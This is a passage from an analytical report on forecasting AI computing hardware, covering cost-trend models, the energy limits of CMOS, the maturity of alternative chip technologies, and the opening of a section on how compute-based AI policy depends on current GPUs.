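Some forecasters predict costs from cumulative production rather than time. Under Wright's law, proposed by an aircraft engineer in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law does only slightly better than forecasts based on time, and that when one forecast is too high or too low, the other usually is too. If production grows exponentially, the two methods give nearly the same curve.

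### What happens when the trend breaks

In the random-walk model, the drift never changes. If a cost has been falling by a third each year ($\mu = -0.4$) and the decline stops five years into the forecast, the forecast for year 15 will be too low by a factor of $e^{4} \approx 55$, far outside the factor-of-3.3 range in the earlier example. The industry made this kind of error when it projected clock speeds for 2020 that were 14 times too high.

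Farmer and Lafond reply that several of their 53 histories contain breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them, and that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair answer for someone who forecasts many technologies and cares about the average, but it is less reassuring for someone forecasting a single technology that faces a known physical obstacle.

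The study also began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. That makes sense when studying improving technologies, but a forecaster cannot know in advance which ones will keep improving.

The method can estimate the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another by a given year, as Farmer and Lafond show for solar panels. To compare an optical processor with a CMOS chip this way, an analyst would need several years of prices for both. So although the method works for computing as a whole, an analyst cannot use it to predict when a successor that is not yet on sale will take over.

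### What a dollar buys today

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%). That is a doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

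Three years of data is a short basis for a 15-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond's full formula for the expected error gives a finite answer only when $m$ is greater than three, and three annual figures contain only two yearly changes. A longer comparison gives some support to the 49%. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's 2016 P100, an improvement that also works out to 49% a year.

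Other measurements give other rates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used 27% a year and suggested that 20% was more realistic for the years after 2008. Kurzweil has put the growth in price-performance at roughly a doubling every year. Small differences in the rate become enormous over 15 years:

| Source of the rate | Growth per year | Improvement after 15 years |
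|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, lower rate | 20% | 15-fold |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, main rate | 27% | 36-fold |
| Epoch AI, low end | 36% | 100-fold |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 49% | 400-fold |
| Epoch AI, high end | 66% | 2,000-fold |
| Kurzweil | 100% | 33,000-fold |

The disagreement is partly about what to count. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's H100 gave 27% more performance per dollar in early 2023 than its predecessor, the A100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared complete systems built from the same two chips, at their launch prices, and found a gain of 110%. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e is almost six times as cost-effective as the H100, although both are CMOS chips. One reason is that Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers and the H100 at what Nvidia charges its customers. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its profit margin, the trend in performance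 per dollar would jump without any change in technology.

These figures also describe peak arithmetic speed, which matters less for generating text than memory speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for chips that run finished models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. The average growth rate also depends on the year the record begins, because Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster and faster over the long run.

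A forecast of total computing power also requires a trend in spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.49, the yearly growth factor for performance per dollar, leaves growth in spending of about 70% a year. Buyers spent around $60 billion on the chips in Epoch's data in the last quarter of 2025. If spending kept growing at that rate, annual spending would exceed today's world economic output in about 12 years. Whichever technology is used, growth in total AI computing power therefore has to slow well before then, or performance per dollar has to rise much faster.

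### How much room CMOS has left

The chip industry plans to keep using transistors for a long time. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research center that works with most large chipmakers, runs to a "0.3-nanometer" generation by 2038. But imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to stop shrinking in 2030, after which engineers will have to stack transistors. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* points out that nothing on a "2-nanometer" chip measures two nanometers, so a smooth chart of the generation names would show only the industry's marketing, not its technical progress.

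Energy is likely to be the harder limit. Cao, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *The future transistors*, describe shrinking transistors while keeping their power low as increasingly challenging, even for the most advanced designs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far engineers could go. They added up the two largest energy costs of a single 4-bit operation, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

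$$E = Q N + C_L L N V^2$$

In this equation, $N$ is the number of transistors that switch and the number of wires, $Q$ is the energy lost per switch, $C_L$ is the capacitance of a meter of wire, $L$ is the average length of a wire and $V$ is the voltage. No one knows the ultimate values, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range. For example, they assumed that between 30 and 3,000 transistors would have to switch and that the voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges.

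The central estimate of the limit was about 200 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the limit could easily be 40 times or 1,000 times. The energy efficiency of graphics processors has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, starting from 2023, they would reach a 40-fold gain around 2037, a 200-fold gain around 2044 and a 1,000-fold gain around 2050. Progress would probably slow before reaching the limit, so the trend could break earlier than these dates.

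A limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computing a dollar can buy. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If chips were free, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computing, because the electricity would still cost $3,000. If they also became 207 times as energy efficient, it would buy about 2,300 times as much. By this estimate, that is the most CMOS can provide at constant electricity prices, and computing per dollar would reach that limit in less than 20 years if it grew 49% a year.

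The calculation deliberately leaves out analog, optical and reversible computing, computing inside memory, and nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, so its limit applies only to the present paradigm. Anyone who extends today's trend to 2050 is therefore probably also assuming, without saying so, that one of these alternatives will have succeeded by then.

### The argument for less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that such a success is very unlikely by 2043. They wrote their essay for a contest about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Sanders had studied alternatives to the silicon transistor for his doctorate. They give a 20% chance that by about 2035 somebody will invent a device that beats the transistor on both cost and energy and that factories can mass-produce. If so, they give a 5% chance that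 it will be more than ten times better, which they consider the minimum for displacing silicon quickly. If it is, they see a 30% chance that industry can scale it up within 5 to 15 years. Together:

$$0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.003$$

The result, 0.3%, is very sensitive to modest changes. Doubling each of the three numbers gives 2.4%, and leaving out the tenfold requirement gives 6%. The requirement is reasonable for a device that needs new factories and new software. It fits their own favorite candidate poorly. That is the tunnel transistor, in which electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it, so the device can switch at a lower voltage. They like it partly because existing processes could make it, but chipmakers adopted strained silicon for gains of only 15 to 20%, since it too fitted into existing factories. (The manufacturing may be harder than they suggest. The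 NNCTA, a US network for assessing critical technologies, reported from a pilot survey of experts that controlling tunneling properly is expensive because it requires very precise crystal growth.)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite the fact that no technology has displaced the silicon transistor in 60 years. This base rate covers only three 20-year periods, which is compatible with a chance of displacement of up to 63% per period, so it can't by itself justify an estimate near 1%. Development times are better evidence. In their six examples of improved transistors and manufacturing methods, 12 to 40 years passed between the first prototype and mass production, and 2043 is now only 17 years away. A device that nobody has yet demonstrated would have to be developed unusually quickly to reach mass production by then.

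They took the absence of investment as their clearest evidence and noted that shares in the quantum computing company D-Wave had fallen by 95%. By late 2025, investors valued the company at billions of dollars. Neither the fall nor the later valuation is strong evidence of whether its machines will be running AI in 2043.

IEEE Spectrum (2022), an engineering magazine, asked seven specialists about the transistor in 2047. Sayeef Salahuddin of the University of California, Berkeley, said that "transistors will remain the most important computing element". Sri Samavedam of imec agreed that this would hold for "a majority of the general-purpose compute applications". Samavedam added that a new concept usually takes about 20 years to reach manufacturing, so laboratories have probably already demonstrated the switch that will be used in 2047. Tsu-Jae King Liu, also of Berkeley, thought so too,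 but Salahuddin did not think anyone had invented it yet.

These statements support a low probability but not a specific figure, because none of the specialists gave one. All of them work on transistors or transistor-based chips, so they would have less reason to follow rival technologies closely. They were also asked a different question. A chip that multiplied matrices with light or in analog memory would still need ordinary transistors to control it and convert its signals, so Salahuddin could be right about 2047 even if most AI arithmetic had moved to a new device by then.

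An estimate of a few percent for the chance that another technology will completely replace CMOS in AI by 2043 would be about as well supported as 0.3%. It would be much easier for a new device to become competitive for some AI work, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't estimate the chance of that.

### What if AI does the research?

Past trends and delays come from a time when people did nearly all the research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that even advanced AI would face the same difficulties in replacing silicon as human engineers do. This is one of their weaker claims, because AI can help with some of those difficulties more than others. For example, they expected compilers and software for a new kind of chip to take years, but AI systems have since become very good at programming. AI still cannot speed up some physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to set.

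Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes a "chip technology feedback loop", in which AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI. The loop includes the research that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML do today. In a simple model, it accelerates if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles chip performance, and it slows down otherwise. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine the conditions for acceleration in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, but they call it a rough note and are less confident in its conclusions. Forethought accepts that progress must eventually meet physical limits.

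The clearest results so far are in the design of conventional chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google included the simplified circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. The improvement was small, but engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily.

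For the next decade, there are mostly goals rather than forecasts. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) aims to make AI training and use 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, partly by having AI automate chip design. Efficiency would have to double every year, whereas that of graphics processors has doubled every 2.7 years in the past. Some of the gain would have to come from better algorithms and from putting computing and memory closer together, so the target can exceed Ho and colleagues' limit without contradicting it. The paper also notes that AI changes within months, while hardware takes years.

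Much of that time goes to manufacturing and construction, because the feedback loop can't complete a cycle until someone has made the better chips and switched them on. A chip spends months in the factory from first step to last. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even a very large data center, which is much simpler than a chip factory, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch.

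Device research has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a new device needs 40 test batches, one after another, and each spends three months in the factory, for a total of ten years. If engineers spend another five years studying the results and planning the next batches, AI that did this work instantly would cut the project from 15 years to ten. To save more, it would have to predict the results of some batches instead of running them, or find ways to run batches in parallel. Better simulations might help with the predictions, but the physics is often least certain for the devices that most need testing.

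AI is likely to speed up the design of CMOS chips before it speeds up the arrival of a replacement, because a new CMOS design can use an existing factory and engineers can check much of it by computer before they make anything. Faster CMOS design would steepen the price-performance trend for a time, bring the trend's limit closer, and raise the standard that a new device has to beat.

AI would change Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion if it discovered a device more than ten times better in the next few years, but hardly at all if it only sped up manufacturing. They give just a 1% chance that anyone will invent such a device, so even if AI made scaling it up certain, their 0.3% estimate would rise only to 1%.

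## What do the signals say about today's candidates?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that a new device would displace the silicon transistor. Most of the candidates of 2026 are meant to take over only one job, usually multiplying matrices or storing weights, and leave the rest to CMOS. The same questions apply to all of them: how the hardware computes, what a complete system has achieved, what is missing, which stage of arrival it has reached, and what event would show that it had reached the next one.

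### Light as a calculator

An interferometer splits a beam of light in two, slightly delays one half, and recombines the two. If the delay shifts the wave by an angle $\varphi$, a fraction $\cos^2(\varphi/2)$ of the light leaves through one of the two exits, so a shift of 90 degrees multiplies the brightness by 0.5. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix while the light crosses the chip.

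The multiplication itself takes almost no energy. The cost lies in turning numbers into light and back, and in setting the weights. Suppose that one conversion takes $E_c$, setting one weight takes $E_w$, and the chip sends $n$ lists of numbers through an $N$-by-$N$ matrix before changing it. The energy per multiply-and-add is then

$$E = \frac{2E_c}{N} + \frac{E_w}{n}.$$

Large matrices with fixed weights therefore suit light well. Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others, is a poor fit because the model computes both sets of numbers as it runs and $n$ is small. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that an ordinary processor can take 1.5 milliseconds to work out the settings for a 12-by-12 mesh, which is far too long to repeat for every token. Brightness can't be negative, so designs that use it to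 represent numbers need two to four times the hardware and energy to handle positive and negative parts separately.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three kinds of photonic processor, with their converters, lasers and memory. One design, built to quickly change both sets of numbers it multiplies, used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, and Zhu had previously proposed that design. Converting signals took the largest share of the energy, and in the model each extra bit of precision doubles a converter's power use.

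The most complete working system is probably Lightmatter's 2025 processor. According to the company, it ran unmodified versions of an image classifier, the language model BERT and an Atari-playing program, with close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by today's standards. The processor's package contains 50 billion transistors and 1 million photonic components. Its energy efficiency, counting all the electricity it used, was about that of a 2020 GPU.

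The biggest gap in optical computing is memory. Patel and Singh point out that no practical optical memory exists, so the weights and the intermediate results of a conversation have to stay in electronic memory. Even a perfect optical multiplier would therefore save almost nothing when a chip generates text for one user. *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing* (2026) reports a photonic processor used in a diffusion model, but still describes optical computing as being at an early stage, partly because it depends on electronic circuits.

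Photonic processors have only just become products. The German company Q.ANT sells them in small numbers and delivered one to a supercomputing center near Munich in 2025. Showing that they are competitive would require an independent measurement of a complete system running a common language model with less energy per token than the CMOS chips on sale at the time.

### Light as a link

In an easily overlooked foreword to its announcement, Lightmatter wrote, "Today, the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips", and said it was "fully committed" to that problem. Its Passage M1000, announced in 2025, uses light to carry up to 114 terabits of data a second. That is about 14 terabytes a second, or 1.8 times the rate at which a B200 can read from its own memory.

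Other companies have moved in the same direction. Patel and Singh list Celestial AI, which aims to connect processors to distant memory with light, and Ayar Labs, whose backers include Nvidia, AMD and Intel. They conclude that optical communication has become the nearest market for companies pursuing optical computation.

Optical links are easier than optical computing because they don't have to do arithmetic. A receiver only has to tell a 1 from a 0, so it can tolerate noise that would ruin an analog multiplication. Optical fiber already connects machines in AI data centers, and engineers are now moving the optics closer to the processor. HiPEAC (2026), a European network of computing researchers, expects optical connections to lead out of a chip package first and to link the chips inside a package later. The next sign of progress would be a leading AI chip sold in large numbers with optical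 connections in its package.

Success here would make large groups of CMOS chips work better together, and so raise the standard that optical calculators have to beat.

### Analog computing in memory

An analog memory array stores each weight as the electrical conductance $G_{ij}$ of a cell. When the chip applies input voltages $V_j$, each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents add up on a shared wire:

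$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij} V_j$$

This is the matrix multiplication of a neural network, and no weight has to move.

IBM's Hermes research chip does this with phase-change memory. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, show that its 9.76 trillion operations per joule apply only to a low-precision mode. In high-precision mode it performs 2.48 trillion. The figure for Nvidia's H100 is 5.65 trillion if half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them, and about 2.8 trillion otherwise. Compared with this lower figure, Hermes is about 3.5 times as efficient at low precision and slightly less efficient at high precision. Hermes is made with an older manufacturing process, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. But it holds only about 4.2 million weights, so a small language model with 8 billion weights would need about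 1,900 of these chips.

Accuracy is a further difficulty because conductances vary from cell to cell and drift over time. IBM researchers made some progress in 2025 by retraining language models of up to about 4 billion weights to tolerate such errors. In simulations of analog hardware, the models did about as well as digital models with 4-bit weights. Katti and colleagues have high hopes for another cell, a ferroelectric diode that can store up to five bits. The largest array they describe has 128 by 128 cells, and an 8-billion-weight model would need about half a million of those. (Jariwala's group helped develop the diode, so the review isn't a neutral judge of it.)

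Companies including the American firm Mythic have sold analog chips for image recognition. But news about "in-memory" computing is often about digital chips. d-Matrix and Axelera AI, for example, do ordinary binary arithmetic in or next to on-chip memory, so their success would be little evidence for analog circuits. The signal to look for is an analog system that holds an entire language model of several billion weights and uses less energy per token than digital chips at the same accuracy.

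### Neuromorphic chips

In most neuromorphic chips, an artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends out a pulse of its own, a spike, when the total passes a threshold. A neuron that receives nothing uses very little energy. The drawback is that engineers who convert an ordinary network to spikes usually have to spread each calculation over many time steps. If a share $a$ of the neurons spikes in each of $T$ steps, the spiking chip saves energy only when

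$$a\,T\,E_{\text{spike}} < E_{\text{multiply-add}}.$$

If 10% of neurons spike in each of 20 steps, each connection handles two spikes per calculation on average, so a spiking network saves energy only if handling a spike takes less than half the energy of a multiply-and-add.

Intel's Loihi 2 chip reaches 15 trillion operations per joule in Katti and colleagues' comparison, well above the H100, but matching one H100's throughput would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips. Intel's Hala Point system already connects 1,152 of them. China's Darwin Monkey has more than 2 billion artificial neurons and draws about 2,000 watts. These figures don't show how well either system runs useful AI.

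In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it generated text up to three times as fast as a comparable conventional model on a small GPU, using half the energy. But they also changed the model's design, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the chip. Patel and Singh estimate that the largest spiking language models are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of commercial ones.

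IBM's NorthPole often appears in the same lists, and it has up to five times the H100's energy efficiency on image recognition. But it is a digital chip with memory beside each core and doesn't use spikes, so its efficiency is not evidence for spiking hardware.

Neuromorphic hardware has been on sale for years. SpiNNcloud Systems sells large machines, and BrainChip licenses a low-power design for sensors. Small robots are a natural use because their cameras and motion sensors produce data in bursts. Researchers have already flown a small drone with a Loihi chip handling both vision and control. Katti and colleagues think racks of neuromorphic chips alongside GPUs are unlikely in the near term because the software isn't ready. A more realistic next step would be for the maker of a mass-market device to choose a spiking chip after testing it against an ordinary low-power AI chip.

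### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

Engineers normally suppress noise in circuits, but these chips depend on it. A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, jumps at random between 0 and 1, and its input $I$ controls how much time it spends at 1:

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-I}}$$

Engineers connect p-bits so that each one's state affects the inputs of others. The network then moves randomly among combinations of 0s and 1s, and the connections determine how often each combination appears. Reading the network repeatedly produces random samples from a probability distribution, and some kinds of generative AI need such samples.

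Thermodynamic chips do something similar with continuously varying voltages. If a matrix $A$ describes how the circuits affect each other, noise makes their voltages vary together in a pattern proportional to the inverse matrix $A^{-1}$. A digital computer needs many steps to invert a matrix, but here an engineer lets the circuits settle and measures how their voltages vary. Normal Computing, an American startup, has shown this with eight connected circuits. A laptop inverts an 8-by-8 matrix in microseconds, so the experiment demonstrates the principle but no practical advantage.

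In October 2025 another startup, Extropic, estimated that its design could generate simple images of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The estimate is for a modeled chip on one of the easiest tests in machine learning, and nobody has measured the saving on a full system. Sampling chips also suit today's language models poorly, because these models make only one random choice per token, after billions of deterministic multiplications. They would depend on a different kind of model becoming popular, much as GPUs depended on neural networks.

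This is still a laboratory technology for AI. It would reach the next stage if customers could buy a chip and test it on a task of their own.

### Superconducting and reversible logic

HiPEAC recommends that Europe develop superconducting processors for data centers. The argument is that cooling takes a roughly fixed amount of power, $P_0$, while each operation takes much less energy than in CMOS. If the energies per operation are $e_s$ and $e_c$, the superconducting machine wins once it performs more than

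$$R = \frac{P_0}{e_c - e_s}$$

operations a second. HiPEAC claims that "petascale" systems, which perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, easily pass this point.

That is very doubtful for AI. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, while a cooler that removes one or two watts at 4 kelvin draws around 10 kilowatts. The claim is more plausible for scientific computing. An H100 does about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a petascale machine needs 15 of them, which also draw about 10 kilowatts. At that scale the superconducting machine only breaks even on power, and it would need to be much larger to use clearly less.

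The best superconducting processors are small. In 2021 researchers at Yokohama National University described a 4-bit one with more than 20,000 superconducting junctions. HiPEAC says the technology lacks libraries of standard circuits, connections to ordinary memory, and suitable cooling and stacking methods. It also expects superconducting machines to have less memory than conventional ones, which makes them a poor match for language models. Superconducting circuits have niche uses elsewhere, but their use in AI is still at the laboratory stage. To make a case for them in AI, researchers would have to run a standard neural network on them and include the refrigerator's electricity in the result.

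Reversible logic attacks the energy problem at room temperature. An ordinary circuit turns about $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2$ into heat each time it charges or discharges a wire. A reversible circuit performs steps that it can undo, so it can return most of the charge to the power supply. If it charges the wire gradually over a time $t$, through a resistance $R_w$, the loss is only about

$$E \approx \frac{R_w C}{t}\,C V^2.$$

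Running a reversible chip ten times more slowly cuts the energy it loses per operation tenfold, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many circuits. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 costs about $30,000 and uses $3,000 of electricity in five years. A buyer who replaced it with ten equally expensive chips, each a tenth as fast, would save $2,700 on electricity and spend $270,000 more on hardware. Reversible chips would therefore make economic sense only if they were very cheap or electricity were very scarce.

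Vaire Computing, a startup, reported in 2025 that a small reversible-logic test chip had recovered part of its energy. Reversible logic won't be a serious candidate for AI until a chip runs a neural network with less total energy than conventional CMOS, counting the energy used by the circuits that recycle the charge, at a similar hardware cost per operation.

### Quantum computers: codes and AI

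A quantum algorithm works by making wrong answers cancel out, as waves do. This happens to suit factoring, because a hidden repeating pattern reveals a number's factors. The input is also tiny, at 2,048 bits for an RSA-2048 key, and the answer is at most that long.

Researchers have cut the estimated size of a code-breaking machine about a thousandfold without assuming better hardware:

| Year of estimate | Physical qubits to break RSA 2048 | Time |
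|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1 billion | About a day |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |

Craig Gidney of Google made both estimates, the 2019 one with Martin Ekerå. Both estimates assume that one operation in a thousand fails. Gidney reduced the number of qubits in 2025 mainly by calculating with smaller, approximate numbers and storing idle qubits more densely. Part of the reduction comes from running the machine for longer. The 2019 machine would use 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits running for a full week would use 168 million. But a machine a twentieth of the size is much easier to build, and someone trying to break a valuable key can usually wait a week.

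Anyone who watched only the hardware would have missed this, though the hardware has improved too. In 2024 Google showed that each enlargement of an error-correcting code on its 105-qubit Willow chip roughly halved the error rate, one of the milestones the National Academies committee had set. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in 2025, has 98 qubits and makes fewer than one error per thousand two-qubit operations, but it runs far more slowly than the machine Gidney assumed. Going from about 100 qubits to a million still takes about 13 doublings.

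None of this makes quantum computers useful for AI, which has enormous inputs. Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer estimated in 2023 that even a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits could read only about a gigabit a second. At that speed, loading the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model once would take 19 minutes. Nvidia's H200 can read the same weights 34 times a second, by Patel and Singh's figures.

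Quantum computers are on sale, but they have not become competitive for any established AI task. To do so, a quantum machine would have to beat the best conventional program on a useful problem with a small input and output. Better signs of progress toward codebreaking are a growing number of logical qubits that can carry out long calculations, and further cuts to the required machine size. A government could reasonably replace its encryption now while ignoring quantum hardware in its AI plans.

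### Chips with one model built in

The most striking AI hardware of 2026 uses no new physics. Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds the weights of one model into the transistors and wiring of an ordinary CMOS chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them.

Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic, the company's chief executive, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it generates 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power. Outsiders can at least confirm the speed through a public demo, whose responses Willison (2026) describes as almost instant in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens a second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq, two makers of fast AI chips, on the same model.

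HC1's speed advantage over Nvidia's H200 depends on how the GPU is used. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) repeats a company claim that HC1 is 73 times as fast, which implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200, as one would expect with 16-bit weights. HC1's weights have only three or six bits, and Bajic admits that this lowers the quality of its answers. Patel and Singh calculate that an H200 with 4-bit weights could reach up to 1,200 tokens a second, which would reduce HC1's advantage to about 14 times. The comparison also uses speed for a single user, where GPUs are weakest. A GPU serving hundreds of people at once can produce well over 10,000 tokens a second in total on a model this small. The claims about power and cost are harder to accept without an independent measurement of energy per token on a fully loaded server.

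Conversations also need memory. Patel and Singh calculate that the intermediate results for about 4,000 tokens of this model take 537 megabytes at 16 bits. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so holding these results would take about 26 billion transistors, roughly half of HC1's 53 billion. Long conversations would require reducing the precision of the results or storing them elsewhere.

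The main drawback is that each chip runs only one base model, apart from small adjustments. Taalas says that adapting the chip to a new model takes two months and changes only two of its more than 100 layers. Still, Llama 3.1 was about 19 months old when HC1 appeared. If buyers kept a GPU for five years but replaced a model-specific chip every year, a 20-fold advantage in building cost would shrink to fourfold. Capacity is also limited. HC1 is about as large as a single chip can be and holds 8 billion weights. The next generation is meant to hold about 20 billion, so a model with a trillion weights would need around 50 chips.

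In August 2026 AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls HC1 a test chip, and Taalas labels it a "Technology Demonstrator". People can use it through a trial service, so it is somewhere between a demonstration and a product, and it has a good claim to being competitive at one narrow task. The hardest test of the idea would be whether AMD could sell a system running a current, much larger model and customers would still buy it after that model's successor came out.

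### What the money indicates

Investors have put large sums into unusual AI chips. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, reports that Etched, which makes chips for the type of network behind language models, has raised $800 million in total, and Axelera more than $450 million. Fractile, a British company working on in-memory computing, raised $220 million in May. Adding Lightmatter's $850 million and Taalas's $219 million brings the sum to about $2.5 billion. In late 2025, buyers spent that much on AI chips every four days.

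The companies' products are more informative than the total invested. Etched, Axelera and Taalas build digital CMOS chips, and Lightmatter's recent products are mostly optical links. Most of this money therefore funds specialized silicon and better connections between chips, with little going to new devices.

Customer orders are usually better evidence than investment, because a venture fund can profit even if most of its bets fail, while a data center needs chips that work. Etched says it has more than $1 billion in signed contracts, and news reports say Anthropic has discussed a purchase from Fractile, whose chips are due in 2027. Paid deliveries and repeat orders would be much stronger evidence. AMD's purchase of Taalas is also fairly good evidence, since AMD has the engineers to judge the technology and sells a rival product. But AMD didn't disclose the price, and it may have wanted the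 team as much as the chip.

### Four published outlooks

The UK government's *RTA* is the most cautious of four recent outlooks. It expects hybrid systems but sets no date. One of its examples is optical links between chips, which fits the evidence so far well. The assessment's only figure with a deadline is for the British semiconductor market's revenue in 2030.

GESDA, a Swiss foundation that asks scientists to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, is much bolder in *Unconventional Computing*. It expects photonic hardware to become a mainstream AI technology within five years, while Patel and Singh place optical computing for the largest language models firmly in the research stage. GESDA's forecast is also very hard to reconcile with its own view that catching up with silicon is an enormous challenge and its doubt that optical parts can shrink to the size of transistors, unless "mainstream" includes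 optical links. GESDA is more careful about the near future of neuromorphic chips. It expects their control software to remain in research robots and lag behind deep learning for five years, but to dominate AI in robots and other physical devices within ten.

HiPEAC wrote its outlook for the European Commission, and much of it concerns what Europe should do rather than what will happen. It says that, in general, specialized approaches including photonic, spiking and quantum processors are all more efficient than digital CMOS because they handle a narrower range of tasks. Lightmatter's processor is one exception to this claim. The evidence better supports HiPEAC's warning that specialization is risky when algorithms change quickly.

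Katti and colleagues, who give the clearest numbers, expect analog and neuromorphic approaches to improve energy efficiency 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years. But their baseline is a 28-nanometer CMOS process, which was already old in 2020. If GPUs keep doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, they will improve 47-fold between 2020 and 2035 without any new paradigm, so buyers might have no reason to switch even if the forecast comes true.

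| Outlook | Statement | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| *RTA* | New paradigms will probably join classical computing in hybrid systems | No deadline or probability, so hardly possible |
| GESDA | Photonic hardware is mainstream in AI within 5 years | Needs a fixed start date and a minimum share of AI computing, with links excluded |
| GESDA | Neuromorphic computing dominates AI in physical devices within 10 years | Compare the processors in robots sold that year |
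| HiPEAC | Optics reach the edge of the chip package before they connect chips inside it | Check the order in which products go on sale |
| Katti and colleagues | Analog and neuromorphic approaches bring a 10- to 100-fold gain within 10 to 20 years | Measure whole systems, and compare them with CMOS of the same year as well |
| Katti and colleagues | Quantum computing is unlikely to transform computing before the second half of the century | Wrong if it clearly does so earlier |

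### Where each candidate stands

The stages below refer to use in AI, and a stricter judge could place several candidates one stage lower. Optical links appear separately because they connect processors but don't compute.

| Candidate | Stage reached | Main thing missing | Event that would show the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical links | In wide use between machines | Low-cost optics inside the chip package | A leading AI chip sells in volume with built-in optical connections |
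| Photonic processors | Product on sale, in small numbers | Optical memory and cheap signal conversion | Outsiders measure less energy per token than on current CMOS |
| Analog computing in memory | Product on sale, for small tasks | Capacity and stable accuracy | A system holds a whole language model and beats digital chips at equal accuracy |
| Neuromorphic chips | Product on sale, for sensors and research | Software and good training methods | A mass-market manufacturer picks one over an ordinary low-power AI chip |
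| Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips | Laboratory demonstration | A popular AI method that needs them | Customers can buy one and test it on their own task |
| Superconducting logic | Laboratory demonstration | Cold memory and large-scale manufacturing | A processor for neural networks goes on sale, with cooling included in its energy figures |
| Reversible logic | Laboratory demonstration | Speed at an acceptable hardware cost | A chip that uses less total energy than CMOS on a neural network goes on sale |
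| Quantum computers | Product on sale, with no established AI use | Reliable qubits and a suitable AI problem | One beats the best conventional program on a useful AI task |
| Chips with one model built in | Between demonstration and product | Room for large models and a long enough useful life | Customers buy systems that run a large, current model |

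## How can AI policy be planned when neither the technology nor the date is known?

Legislators can't wait to see which of these events happens first, because several important AI rules already depend on how chips work. The rules fit today's GPUs well, but officials who want to keep the rules working have to find out where they would fail on other hardware, compare policies across several possible futures, and decide in advance what evidence would lead them to change policy.

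### What today's rules take for granted

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. All four are facts about the present paradigm: large training runs are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can measure computing power, and only a few companies can make the best hardware.

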